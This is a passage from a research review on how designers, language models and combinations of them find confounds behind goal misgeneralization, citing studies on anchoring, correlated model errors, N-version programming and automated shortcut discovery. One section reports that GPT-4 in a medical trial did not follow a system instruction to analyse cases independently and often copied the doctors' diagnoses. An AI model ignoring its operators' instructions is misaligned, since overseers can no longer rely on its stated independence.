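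It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. A premortem helps a team partly because people raise problems they would otherwise keep to themselves out of politeness, and that benefit doesn't apply to a model. But a designer could still ask the model to assume a failure, for example by telling it that the CoinRun agent did well in training and then pursued the wrong goal in new levels, and asking what the agent had learned. The model would then be explaining a specific failure instead of searching for any possible problem. Sheth and colleagues' models found many missing variables when told that something was missing. However, before the agent has failed, nobody can give the model the most useful clue, that the agent ran past the coin.

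### How the order of work could matter

The person and the language model can also affect each other's lists, depending on who goes first. Siddique models this mathematically for safety engineering, defining quality as the share of all safety-critical issues that the final analysis includes, which is the same idea as coverage. In the worked example, a person alone finds 85% of the issues and a language model alone finds 65%.

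If the language model writes first and a person reviews its list, the person can still add some of the 35% that the model missed. Siddique describes four mechanisms that make this less likely and calls their combined effect the competence shadow. Applied to CoinRun, they could look like this:

| Mechanism | Possible effect on the designer | Assumed share of ability left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Thinks only within the model's headings, such as visuals, physics and enemies | 0.8 |
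| Attention | Spends most of the time checking the model's entries | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | Thinks of the coin's position but drops it because the model didn't mention it | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Has less time because a manager saw how fast the model was | 0.6 |

Multiplying the four shares gives about 0.10. The reviewer's chance of catching an issue that the model missed therefore falls from 85% to about 8.6%, and the final analysis covers 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68% of the issues. That is 17 percentage points less than the reviewer would have found alone.

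All four shares are illustrative. The 0.3 for attention comes from Siddique's estimate, not a measurement, of how much effort goes into checking. The formula also assumes that someone with 30% of the time finds 30% as many problems. People who notice the easiest problems first would find more than that.

For the review to be no worse than the person alone, the language model has to find a share m of the issues that satisfies

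$$m \ge \frac{h(1-c)}{1-ch}$$

where h is the share the person finds alone and c is the product of the four assumed shares. Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, but with the numbers above the formula gives 84%. A language model would have to be almost as good as the person before it could safely go first.

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others:

| Arrangement | Issues found in the worked example |
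|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% |
| Model writes first, person reviews | 68% |
| Three people and the model work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
| Person does the analysis, model only formats and cross-checks documents | 84% |
| Person writes first, model looks for gaps | 90% |

The two best results aren't directly comparable. Separate work involves three people instead of one, and it is the only arrangement whose formula allows for shared blind spots:

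$$1-\rho s-(1-\rho)(1-h)^k(1-m)$$

Here k is the number of people, ρ is the weight given to shared blind spots, and s is the chance that such a blind spot hides an issue from everyone. Siddique sets ρ to 0.3 and s to 0.4, so 12% of the issues stay hidden however many people join. With one person, the formula gives 84% of issues found, slightly less than that person finds alone. Adding a second list can't remove issues from the first, so these values can't describe a single designer working with a model.

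A fairer comparison uses one person in each arrangement, assumes no shared blind spots, and has the person accept 70% of the model's useful additions. Siddique uses that figure for the arrangement where the person goes first. Separate lists then reach 92%, against 90% when the model sees the person's list first. The whole difference comes from assuming that the model misses 30% of what it would otherwise have found once it sees the list, an effect Siddique calls reverse anchoring.

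### Doctors who answered first

A medical trial offers some evidence about reverse anchoring. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The others wrote down three diagnoses first, then pasted them into the system along with the case. The system's instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering what the doctor had written.

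The researcher running the sessions noticed that the model didn't seem to follow this instruction. Everett and colleagues then sampled 58 encounters, half from each group. When the model had seen a doctor's three diagnoses, its supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of encounters. To estimate how much the lists would agree without any influence, they compared lists the model had written first with diagnoses from doctors in the other group on the same cases. All three matched in 3%. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

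This wasn't a planned test. The sample covered only two of the six cases, and another model, GPT-4o, labeled answers as matching or not. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The difference in diagnoses is still large, and it appeared despite an explicit instruction meant to prevent it.

The model gave five diagnoses per case, so if it repeated all three of the doctor's, it could add at most two new ones. Forbidding repeats would leave room for five, though the doctor's list could still steer the model towards related diseases. Nobody in the trial asked the model only for diagnoses the doctor had missed. The 48% therefore shows that a model can lose its independence after seeing a person's answers, but it doesn't measure how well such a request would work.

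Seeing human answers can also help a model. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which pooled input from clinicians helped models rank the possible diagnoses in complex cases. However, a person's list may help a model rank the right answer higher while making it harder for the model to think of something nobody has mentioned.

Seeing the model's analysis first did not lower doctors' scores in Everett and colleagues' trial. Doctors who saw it first averaged 85%, compared with 82% for those who answered first and 75% for those using only conventional resources. The difference between the two groups with a model was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the doctors who saw the model's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

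This result need not contradict the competence shadow, since one would expect it when the model is much better than the person at the task. The model alone scored 87%, while the doctors scored 75%. If these scores approximate the share of issues found, Siddique's formula predicts that letting the model go first helps once the model reaches about 73%. For confounds in a new environment, nobody knows whether the model or the person is better.

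### When the model's advice is wrong

A model that goes first can also mislead the person. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

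Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Three of their six recommendations were sound, so if both groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the other three was about twice the average gap. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

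Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice.

An experiment with radiologists found a much larger difference, though it has the same limitation of comparing wrong suggestions with correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experience reduced the effect, as it did for the mechanics with the incomplete fault tree, but did not eliminate it.

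Both experiments used wrong answers, but a shared blind spot is an omission. A doctor can see a wrong diagnosis and question it. If a model's list leaves out the coin's position, the designer sees only a list of sensible factors. An omission could have a weaker effect than a wrong answer, because it gives the designer no false lead to follow, or a stronger one, because it leaves the designer nothing to object to.

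### Separate lists or a request for gaps

Separate lists let a designer see how much the model adds. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record a clinician's diagnosis before revealing the model's, then count the cases where both are wrong. In their example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. If the clinicians had seen the model's answers first, this comparison would reveal little about what either could do alone.

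Few designers could run such an audit on confounds. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint errors occur at more than 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. Even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. There are nowhere near that many training environments with known confounds.

Asking the model what the designer missed also keeps it from repeating factors the designer already has. Suppose the model lists 20 factors without seeing the designer's, and 15 of them are repeats. If one of the 5 new factors is a real confound, the designer gains one useful factor. A request for missed factors that produces 20 new ones would do as well if only one in twenty were real. It can therefore find as many confounds even if seeing the designer's factors makes each new suggestion much less likely to be real, although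 the designer has four times as many to check.

A designer can use both approaches. It makes sense for the designer to write a list first, because they can't forget the model's list once they have read it. They can then get several lists from the model in fresh conversations, where it has no access to theirs, and only afterward show it the merged list and ask for gaps. If some of those conversations also leave out the environment's code, the model's responses might include the question of why the coin is always at the end.

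## Do several models cover more than one?

A designer who has run out of new prompts for one model can ask models from other companies the same question. Their developers used different training data and raters, so one model might list a factor that another never would. But a second model adds little if it misses the same factors as the first.

### Cues that mislead image models

The closest direct test comes from image recognition. A model that has mostly seen fire hydrants on streets may use the street to recognise the hydrant. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that searches for such cues in models that take both images and text.

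For each object, GPT-4 lists 32 cues, which are things that commonly appear in photographs of it, and answers filtering questions about each one, such as whether it can exist without the object and whether it is part of the object. An object detector scores every photograph in a large collection for each remaining cue. The researchers ask the model under test whether it sees the object in the highest- and lowest-scoring photographs. If it recognises the object much more often when the cue is present, the cue is a real confound. Llama 3.2, for example, recognised a hydrant in 96% of street scenes but in only 83% of photographs taken in unusual places such as a warehouse. The researchers also run the test on photographs without the object, to see whether the cue makes the model report the object anyway.

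To check how much the results depended on GPT-4, Hosseini and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. They compared each new cue with the nearest one on GPT-4's list, using embeddings. A similarity above 0.7 meant nearly the same thing, such as "trees" and "pine trees", and a similarity above 0.5 meant a closely related one. HardImageNet has 15 kinds of object with strong misleading cues, and the comparison used 79 everyday kinds from COCO:

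| Model and image collection | Cues that nearly matched one from GPT-4 | Cues at least closely related to one from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HardImageNet | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, HardImageNet | 49.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, COCO | 42.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, COCO | 42.0% | 62.9% |

Hosseini and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that their results don't depend on the choice of language model. That suits their purpose, since they want to find strong cues reliably and put precision ahead of completeness. But only about a third of the second model's cues had no close match on GPT-4's list, so a second list adds less coverage than its length suggests.

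They also print the three full lists for the howler monkey. Sorted by how many models named each cue, and treating "branch" and "tree branch" as one entry and "log" and "fallen logs" as another, the lists contain 42 different cues:

| Named by | Cues |
|---|---|
| All three models | water, rain, cloud, bird, leaf, fruit, flower, branch, insect, tree, sunlight, vine |
| Two of the three | moss, log, sky, nest, liana, rock, nut, soil, dirt |
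| GPT-4 only | underbrush, shade, fallen leaves, stream, banana, bark, foliage, bamboo, coconut |
| Qwen only | butterfly, grass, fern, egg, feather, sloth, snake |
| Gemini only | forest, sun, air, canopy, mud |

For howler monkeys, Qwen and Gemini together add 14 entries to GPT-4's 28, but nearly all of the new entries belong to the same rainforest scene. None of the lists includes a fence or a cage, although people photograph plenty of monkeys in zoos.

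The comparison doesn't include a second list from GPT-4, so it can't show whether a different model adds more than asking the same one again. It also doesn't test whether the cues that only Gemini or Qwen named mislead anything. And it has no human baseline, since people checked the object detector's work but weren't asked to list cues of their own.

The main pipeline also applies filters that a designer looking for rare factors wouldn't want. One drops anything the detector can't locate in a picture, such as sunlight, and another drops words most people wouldn't know, such as "liana". The researchers used neither filter when they compared the models. In a training environment, the equivalent of the first filter would remove lighting and anything that isn't an object, such as episode length.

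An earlier method had people judge possible cues rather than think of them from nothing. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, started from a trained image classifier and picked out the five internal features that contributed most to its recognition of each of 1,000 classes. People then looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and judged whether it responded to the object or to something else. They found 630 misleading features across 357 classes, including human hands for the rhinoceros beetle. The method found no cue for nearly two-thirds of the classes.

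GPT-4 can propose 32 cues for any class, but that doesn't make its lists more complete. Wang and colleagues examined only five features per class, so a class where they found no misleading features could still have some. Their features also came from what a classifier had learned, while GPT-4's cues are guesses until someone tests them. Counting how many of the 630 features GPT-4 proposes would be more informative than comparing list lengths. Human hands would be a good test because they are unrelated to beetles' habitat and appear in the photos largely because of how people photograph beetles.

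### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Measuring shared misses requires known correct answers, which software testing provides. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

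Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Students with different backgrounds still made some of the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, and the student with the most real-time programming experience made several of the same mistakes as others. One shared mistake was an omission, much like an overlooked factor. When three points lie on a straight line, the angle at one of them can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases.

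About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If review works the same way, the confounds that remain after colleagues have reviewed an environment would tend to be ones that most people overlook, and a model with similar tendencies would miss them too.

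### The same specification, forty years later

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using language models with tools for writing and running programs. They gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Each combination of system and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts. Forty-eight passed the acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

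More than half of the 48 programs never failed. The others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That excess looks smaller than the one in 1986, but it was far larger within each programming language, where 419 inputs caused joint failures, compared with between 3 and 24 expected.

The totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. These programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems, but no program from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

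Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Some failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, but the circle mistake looks more like a shared misconception. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect the shared specification of causing common mistakes, but no known published study tests this. An environment's code could likewise cause common mistakes among models that all read it, so a designer might describe the environment differently to each model.

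Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But one program had failed 10,469 times, and without it the averages would have been about 173 for a single program and about 123 for a group. Voting therefore protected much better against an unusual failure than against the common one.

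### Less than half the expected gain

In a larger study later that July, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems from programming contests. Each model wrote five solutions for every combination of five languages and three prompts. One prompt was plain, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked for something unconventional. The researchers discarded solutions that failed basic tests, then simulated majority votes among three or five of the remaining solutions.

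They measured how much of the possible benefit each vote achieved:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

Here R is reliability, the share of problems whose solution passes every test. The numerator is the reliability that voting added over the average single solution, and the denominator is what it would have added if failures were independent. Effectiveness is 1 if voting achieved the full gain expected under independence and 0 if it added nothing.

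Average reliability was 0.88 for one solution, 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. That amounts to an effectiveness of 0.43 and 0.44. The result depended mostly on whether the solutions came from different models:

| What the solutions had in common | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
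| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models is clearly better than asking one model several times, but it achieves less than half of the expected gain. The choice of prompt made little difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. If confounds behave like edge cases, models should agree on the familiar ones and miss many of the same unusual ones. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failure patterns often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on general properties of the input, such as the size of a grid, and ignored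 how the values were arranged. Counting failure patterns would therefore have overstated how much the programs differed, much as counting different wordings overstates how many factors a model has named.

Nogueira and colleagues calculate expected joint failures as if all tests were equally hard, so part of the overlap comes from hard tests. That doesn't weaken the result here, because a factor that is hard for every model is a shared blind spot. A bigger limitation is that most of the twelve models were small or already old, and none was among the strongest available.

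### Matching wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests allow comparisons between far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, which had 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, against a third by chance. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

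Models from the same developer matched more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. A shared architecture, which Kim and colleagues could identify only on HuggingFace, added about 8 points. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. One Helm pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

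Forecasting appears to give an even more striking result. In May 2026 Spiro, in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, published a test of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about events that either happened or didn't. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If k forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

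$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives the equivalent of about 1.2 independent models. Spiro reports 1.3, which is the formula's limit as the number of models grows. By this formula, even a hundred such models would count as fewer than two independent ones.

But the way Spiro defines error inflates the correlation. Each error is a forecast minus the outcome, so two models' errors on the same events move together even when their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen and two models produce unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast adds 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models reach their forecasts in similar ways.

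Spiro also compared the models' biases with those of human forecasters on five topics. Before ChatGPT appeared, people and models tended to overestimate the likelihood of events on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. This is what one would expect if models learn human biases from text, but five topics are too few to establish that they do.

Numerical estimates avoid the problem of a shared yes-or-no outcome. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models answering Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Two models' average errors on the same question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to outliers. Mistakes in the answer key explained only a small part of this correlation.

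*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to proposing confounds. The models had to estimate how strongly each variable in a dataset predicts an outcome before seeing the data. The paper reports error correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between pairs of models (one Claude and two Gemini), though from only 34 estimates. On the real datasets, part of the correlation came from the models making the same mistake of confusing a variable's relationship to the outcome by itself with its relationship when the other variables are held fixed.

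Some tasks give lower figures. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models attempted 500 practical calculation problems, and the correlations between which problems they got right ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. These lower correlations leave more room for one model to succeed where another fails.

### Voting and pooling

Most of this research is about combining answers into one, by voting or averaging. A designer can do something else with lists of factors, which is to pool them and keep everything that any model named. The two methods treat rare factors in opposite ways. If each of five models independently names a factor with probability q, the probability that it survives is:

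| Probability q that one model names the factor | Kept by pooling | Kept by a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.001 |

Voting across models makes common factors more likely to appear and nearly eliminates rare ones, much as preference training does within a single model. For example, if only one model in five proposes the coin's position, it is lost in a vote but would remain in a pooled list.

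Voting makes sense for programs because a user needs one output and a wrong one can do damage. In the July study, no combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, partly because weaker models could outvote it. Weaker models can't outvote a strong one in a pooled list, because their poor suggestions don't remove its good ones.

A designer who pools lists from several models needs to know how often all the models miss the same factor. Kim and colleagues' percentages don't measure this, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

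Pooling the models' lists produces more false leads. For the howler monkey, the pooled list has 42 cues, while keeping only those proposed by at least two of the three models leaves 21. Most of the extra cues are probably harmless, but the designer still has to deal with them. Varying all of them during training could make the task needlessly hard, as the full-width setting did for the running robot. Hosseini and colleagues' pipeline suggests a better way to shorten the list, which is to test each cue and keep those that change the model's behaviour. This takes more work in a training environment, where every test needs new episodes and sometimes a new agent.

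Pooling also can't recover a factor that every model misses. In the earlier example with eight easy factors and two hard ones, two similar proposers together missed 16% of the factors, and five would still miss about 12%. Adding one model with different gaps would help more than adding several that share the same gaps.

### Differences between models that seem to matter

Changing the model helps more than changing the prompt or the programming language, at least in code. But whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to how different they are. In the June study, 65% of the pairs of failing programs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of the pairs from different systems. Among the small models that answered Fermi questions, those from the same family did not make measurably more similar errors than those from different families.

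The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models fail in more similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures on coding problems, because they avoided the simple mistakes that weaker models shared. Both could be true, since a question that two accurate models get wrong may have one especially tempting wrong answer, while a coding problem can go wrong in many ways. The coding result is more relevant to pooled lists because it concerns whether models fail in the same places.

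Training data may matter more than any of these. Wang and colleagues measured how much 89 image classifiers relied on misleading cues and found that very different models had trouble with the same classes. They concluded that training data affects these biases far more than training method does. If that also holds for language models, two companies that train on much the same internet text will produce models with many of the same gaps, even if their methods differ.

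Developers rarely publish enough about their data for a designer to choose models on that basis, but a model's output may substitute for it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and ran pairs of answers through a compression program. If one model's text makes another's easier to compress, the two share patterns of writing. After adjusting for how often each character appeared, they tested whether this similarity predicted shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

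Pairs of models that differed more agreed less on wrong answers, though the effect was not strong. Agreement beyond chance fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. When Tieman and Markou instead sorted the pairs by how much their answers differed in meaning, agreement stayed at about 0.14, so two models can give answers that look different and still fail on the same questions.

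Testing particular pairs may work better than any general rule. In the July study, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair, and they achieved 0.69 of the expected gain with five solutions. One pair of weak models did worse by voting than its members did alone. The researchers could identify the good pair only because they had tests that showed where each model failed.

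## Can factors missing from every list be found or counted?

Pooling lists from several models still leaves out any factor that all of them miss. Most of the proposers so far worked from a description of the task, so their answers depended heavily on what they already considered likely or worth mentioning. Training data could reveal factors they overlooked, because any confound a system learns must be present in its data.

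### Letting a model read the data

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built a pipeline that looks for confounds in the data of text classifiers. Their main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

GPT-4o first read 5,000 pairs in small batches, without their labels, and suggested surface patterns that kept recurring but shouldn't matter for the task. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for "no" or "never" in the second sentence. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after software merged near-duplicates and a second model checked that the code matched its description.

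The pipeline then ran each test on the pairs and counted how often the pattern occurred with each label. A pattern passed if one label was clearly more likely when the pattern was present, and if the association also appeared in a separate part of the data. For example, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the second sentence contained a negation. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

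A pattern's correlation with a label doesn't prove that a classifier uses the pattern. The test had GPT-4o edit examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code for detecting the pattern checked that it was gone, and another model labeled the edited examples without being told the intended label. The classifier counted as relying on the pattern if the edits lowered its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. A person who reviewed 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label.

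The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa relied on six. Ravuru and Srivastava chose these two old models because earlier research had shown which shortcuts they use. The largest effect came from pairs that share several words, where removing the overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by 15 points.

The pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test on both classifiers. It paired words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second, and it raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That may be true, but this test had only 27 edited pairs, and the average drop of 7.4 points was close to the 7.9 for negation, so the classifiers may have used the pattern.

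### Old finds and new ones

The main confounds that UNMASK found in MNLI were word overlap, negation and sentence length, which researchers already knew about. Finding them again is a good check that the pipeline works, but it provides little evidence about blind spots because GPT-4o had probably read about these confounds in training. The prompt also gave text length as an example of a pattern and listed word overlap and length ratios among the things the code could measure.

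The pipeline went a little further on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of its ten patterns contained words for religions, ethnicities and other groups of people. Together they covered six of the eight groups in the dataset's own labels, missing "male" and "female". Three patterns had no counterpart in those labels: frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". Insults hardly count as a confound, since they are much of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point about film reviews, where words like "excellent" correlate with praise because the task measures praise.

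Even so, a model that reads examples can find things that simpler statistics miss. The ten single words that the researchers picked as most associated with toxicity were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight groups.

Reading the data can also turn up factors that nobody would have listed in advance. In one part of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, answers that named a Harry Potter house had 3.6 times the odds of being preferred. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as noise from one topic. They are probably right, but a training environment could contain an equally arbitrary coincidence that does matter. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar search on a reward model, which scores answers during preference training. From 50 pairs of answers, the search identified six possible biases, including a bias toward prestigious language and one toward uncertainty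 expressed in numbers.

### What the filters can't add

Every step of UNMASK after the first repairs, merges or removes candidates, so no later step can add a pattern that GPT-4o never writes down. Showing the model examples makes some patterns easier to generate, much as a different prompt would, but the model still has to detect the pattern and describe it.

The pattern must also be expressible in code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their pipeline can't detect shortcuts based on topic or style. In one part of the preference data, none of the 95 candidates survived, and they couldn't tell whether there were no shortcuts to find or only ones their code couldn't express.

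Some concepts are also hard to convey in plain language. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one model can convey a concept to another. The first model labelled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second was given the labelled texts and wrote down the rule that the first appeared to have followed. The study then compared the labels that the two rules gave to new texts. Of 1,270 concepts, 321 were conveyed about as well as simple rules that a program can check, and scores for 884 were still rising as models became more capable. Scores for the other 65 levelled off below the level of the simple rules, and even GPT-5.6 did not reach that level on any of them.

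Many of the 65 concepts, such as a community's in-jokes, depended on who wrote a text and for whom. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of those. A system could therefore rely on a cue that people recognise but that one model can't explain to another. But the first model always started with a description of the concept, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would notice such a cue unprompted.

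CoinRun presents a more basic problem because every training level had the coin at the end. An odds ratio compares examples that have a pattern with examples that don't, so it can't detect a pattern that every example has. UNMASK also discards patterns found in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, on the assumption that they are part of what the label means. A confound that always accompanies the goal would look the same and be discarded too. The word-overlap pattern with the largest effect appeared in 88.5% of the "implies" pairs, just under the cutoff.

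A designer could still use the editing step to move the coin and watch where the agent goes, but only if someone thinks of moving it.

### Reading an agent's behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) describes an early attempt to counter goal misgeneralization by having a language model review an agent's behavior. The agent was a mouse in the maze game from Langosco and colleagues, where it learns to reach cheese in the upper right corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory paused training two-thirds of the way through, gave GPT-4 Turbo text versions of the mazes and the mouse's paths, and asked where the mouse might fail to reach the cheese.

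GPT-4 identified the confound between the cheese and its location in 80% of queries. The first of the eight suggestions in the printed answer is mazes with moving walls, and the second is a change in the cheese's location. The others include larger mazes, different starting points and fake cheese.

The paths themselves may have contributed very little. Suppose an observer is deciding whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to reach the corner. By Bayes' rule,

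$$\frac{P(\text{corner}\mid\text{path})}{P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{path})}=\frac{P(\text{path}\mid\text{corner})}{P(\text{path}\mid\text{cheese})}\times\frac{P(\text{corner})}{P(\text{cheese})}$$

If the cheese is always in the corner, both kinds of mouse take the same path, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the observer's odds don't change, however many paths they read. GPT-4 could have noticed from the mazes alone that the cheese never moved, or named location because designers often worry about it. It might also have read about this maze, which had been a published example since 2021. Nait El Barj and Sautory report no test in which they left out the paths.

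GPT-4 wasn't very good at reading the paths either. It judged correctly whether a path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 examples, where guessing would be right half the time. The researchers, who already knew the confound, then chose the suggestion about location and set the others aside, but a designer who didn't know it would have eight suggestions to test.

The researchers assumed that a designer might be unable to change the training environment, so they did not train the mouse on mazes with the cheese in different places. They let it run in the new mazes, had GPT-4 choose the better path in 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on GPT-4's choices. The mouse then finished its training in the original mazes with this reward. Its performance in unfamiliar mazes improved in seven of ten settings, which differed in how far the cheese could move during training. It did not improve where the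 cheese was practically fixed, because the goal and its location still coincided there.

### Grouping failures before naming them

A third approach starts from a system's failures and looks for what they have in common. Suppose a classifier misses fire hydrants in photographs taken indoors. It may represent those photographs similarly internally, so an algorithm can group them before anyone has thought of "indoors" as a factor.

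*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods. GEORGE (2020) groups the examples in each class by their internal representations. Spotlight (2022) looks for regions where a model makes many errors. Neither method explains what the examples in a group share. Domino (2022) adds a description using a separate model that links images to text, but that model may have its own biases and has no information about how the classifier reached its answer.

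Konforti and colleagues avoid this problem by using classifiers that make each decision in two stages. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the classifier first estimates whether it shows concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", then bases its diagnosis on those estimates. Their method works as follows:

1. It collects the classifier's errors and finds the concepts that most affect its answers in those cases.
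2. It groups the errors by how confident the classifier was about each of those concepts.
3. It describes each group by the concepts that do most to place examples in it.

The method recovered known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. It doesn't need anyone to guess which group will fail, but it can only describe groups with concepts that experts or another model supplied before training. If the concept list leaves out the relevant factor, the method could group the right errors together but explain them incorrectly.

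Researchers can test language models in a similar way. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for questions that a model answers wrongly and groups the failures. Models with higher error rates had more groups (correlation 0.86). But the number of groups isn't necessarily the number of causes. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, one kind of mistake produced many patterns of failure.

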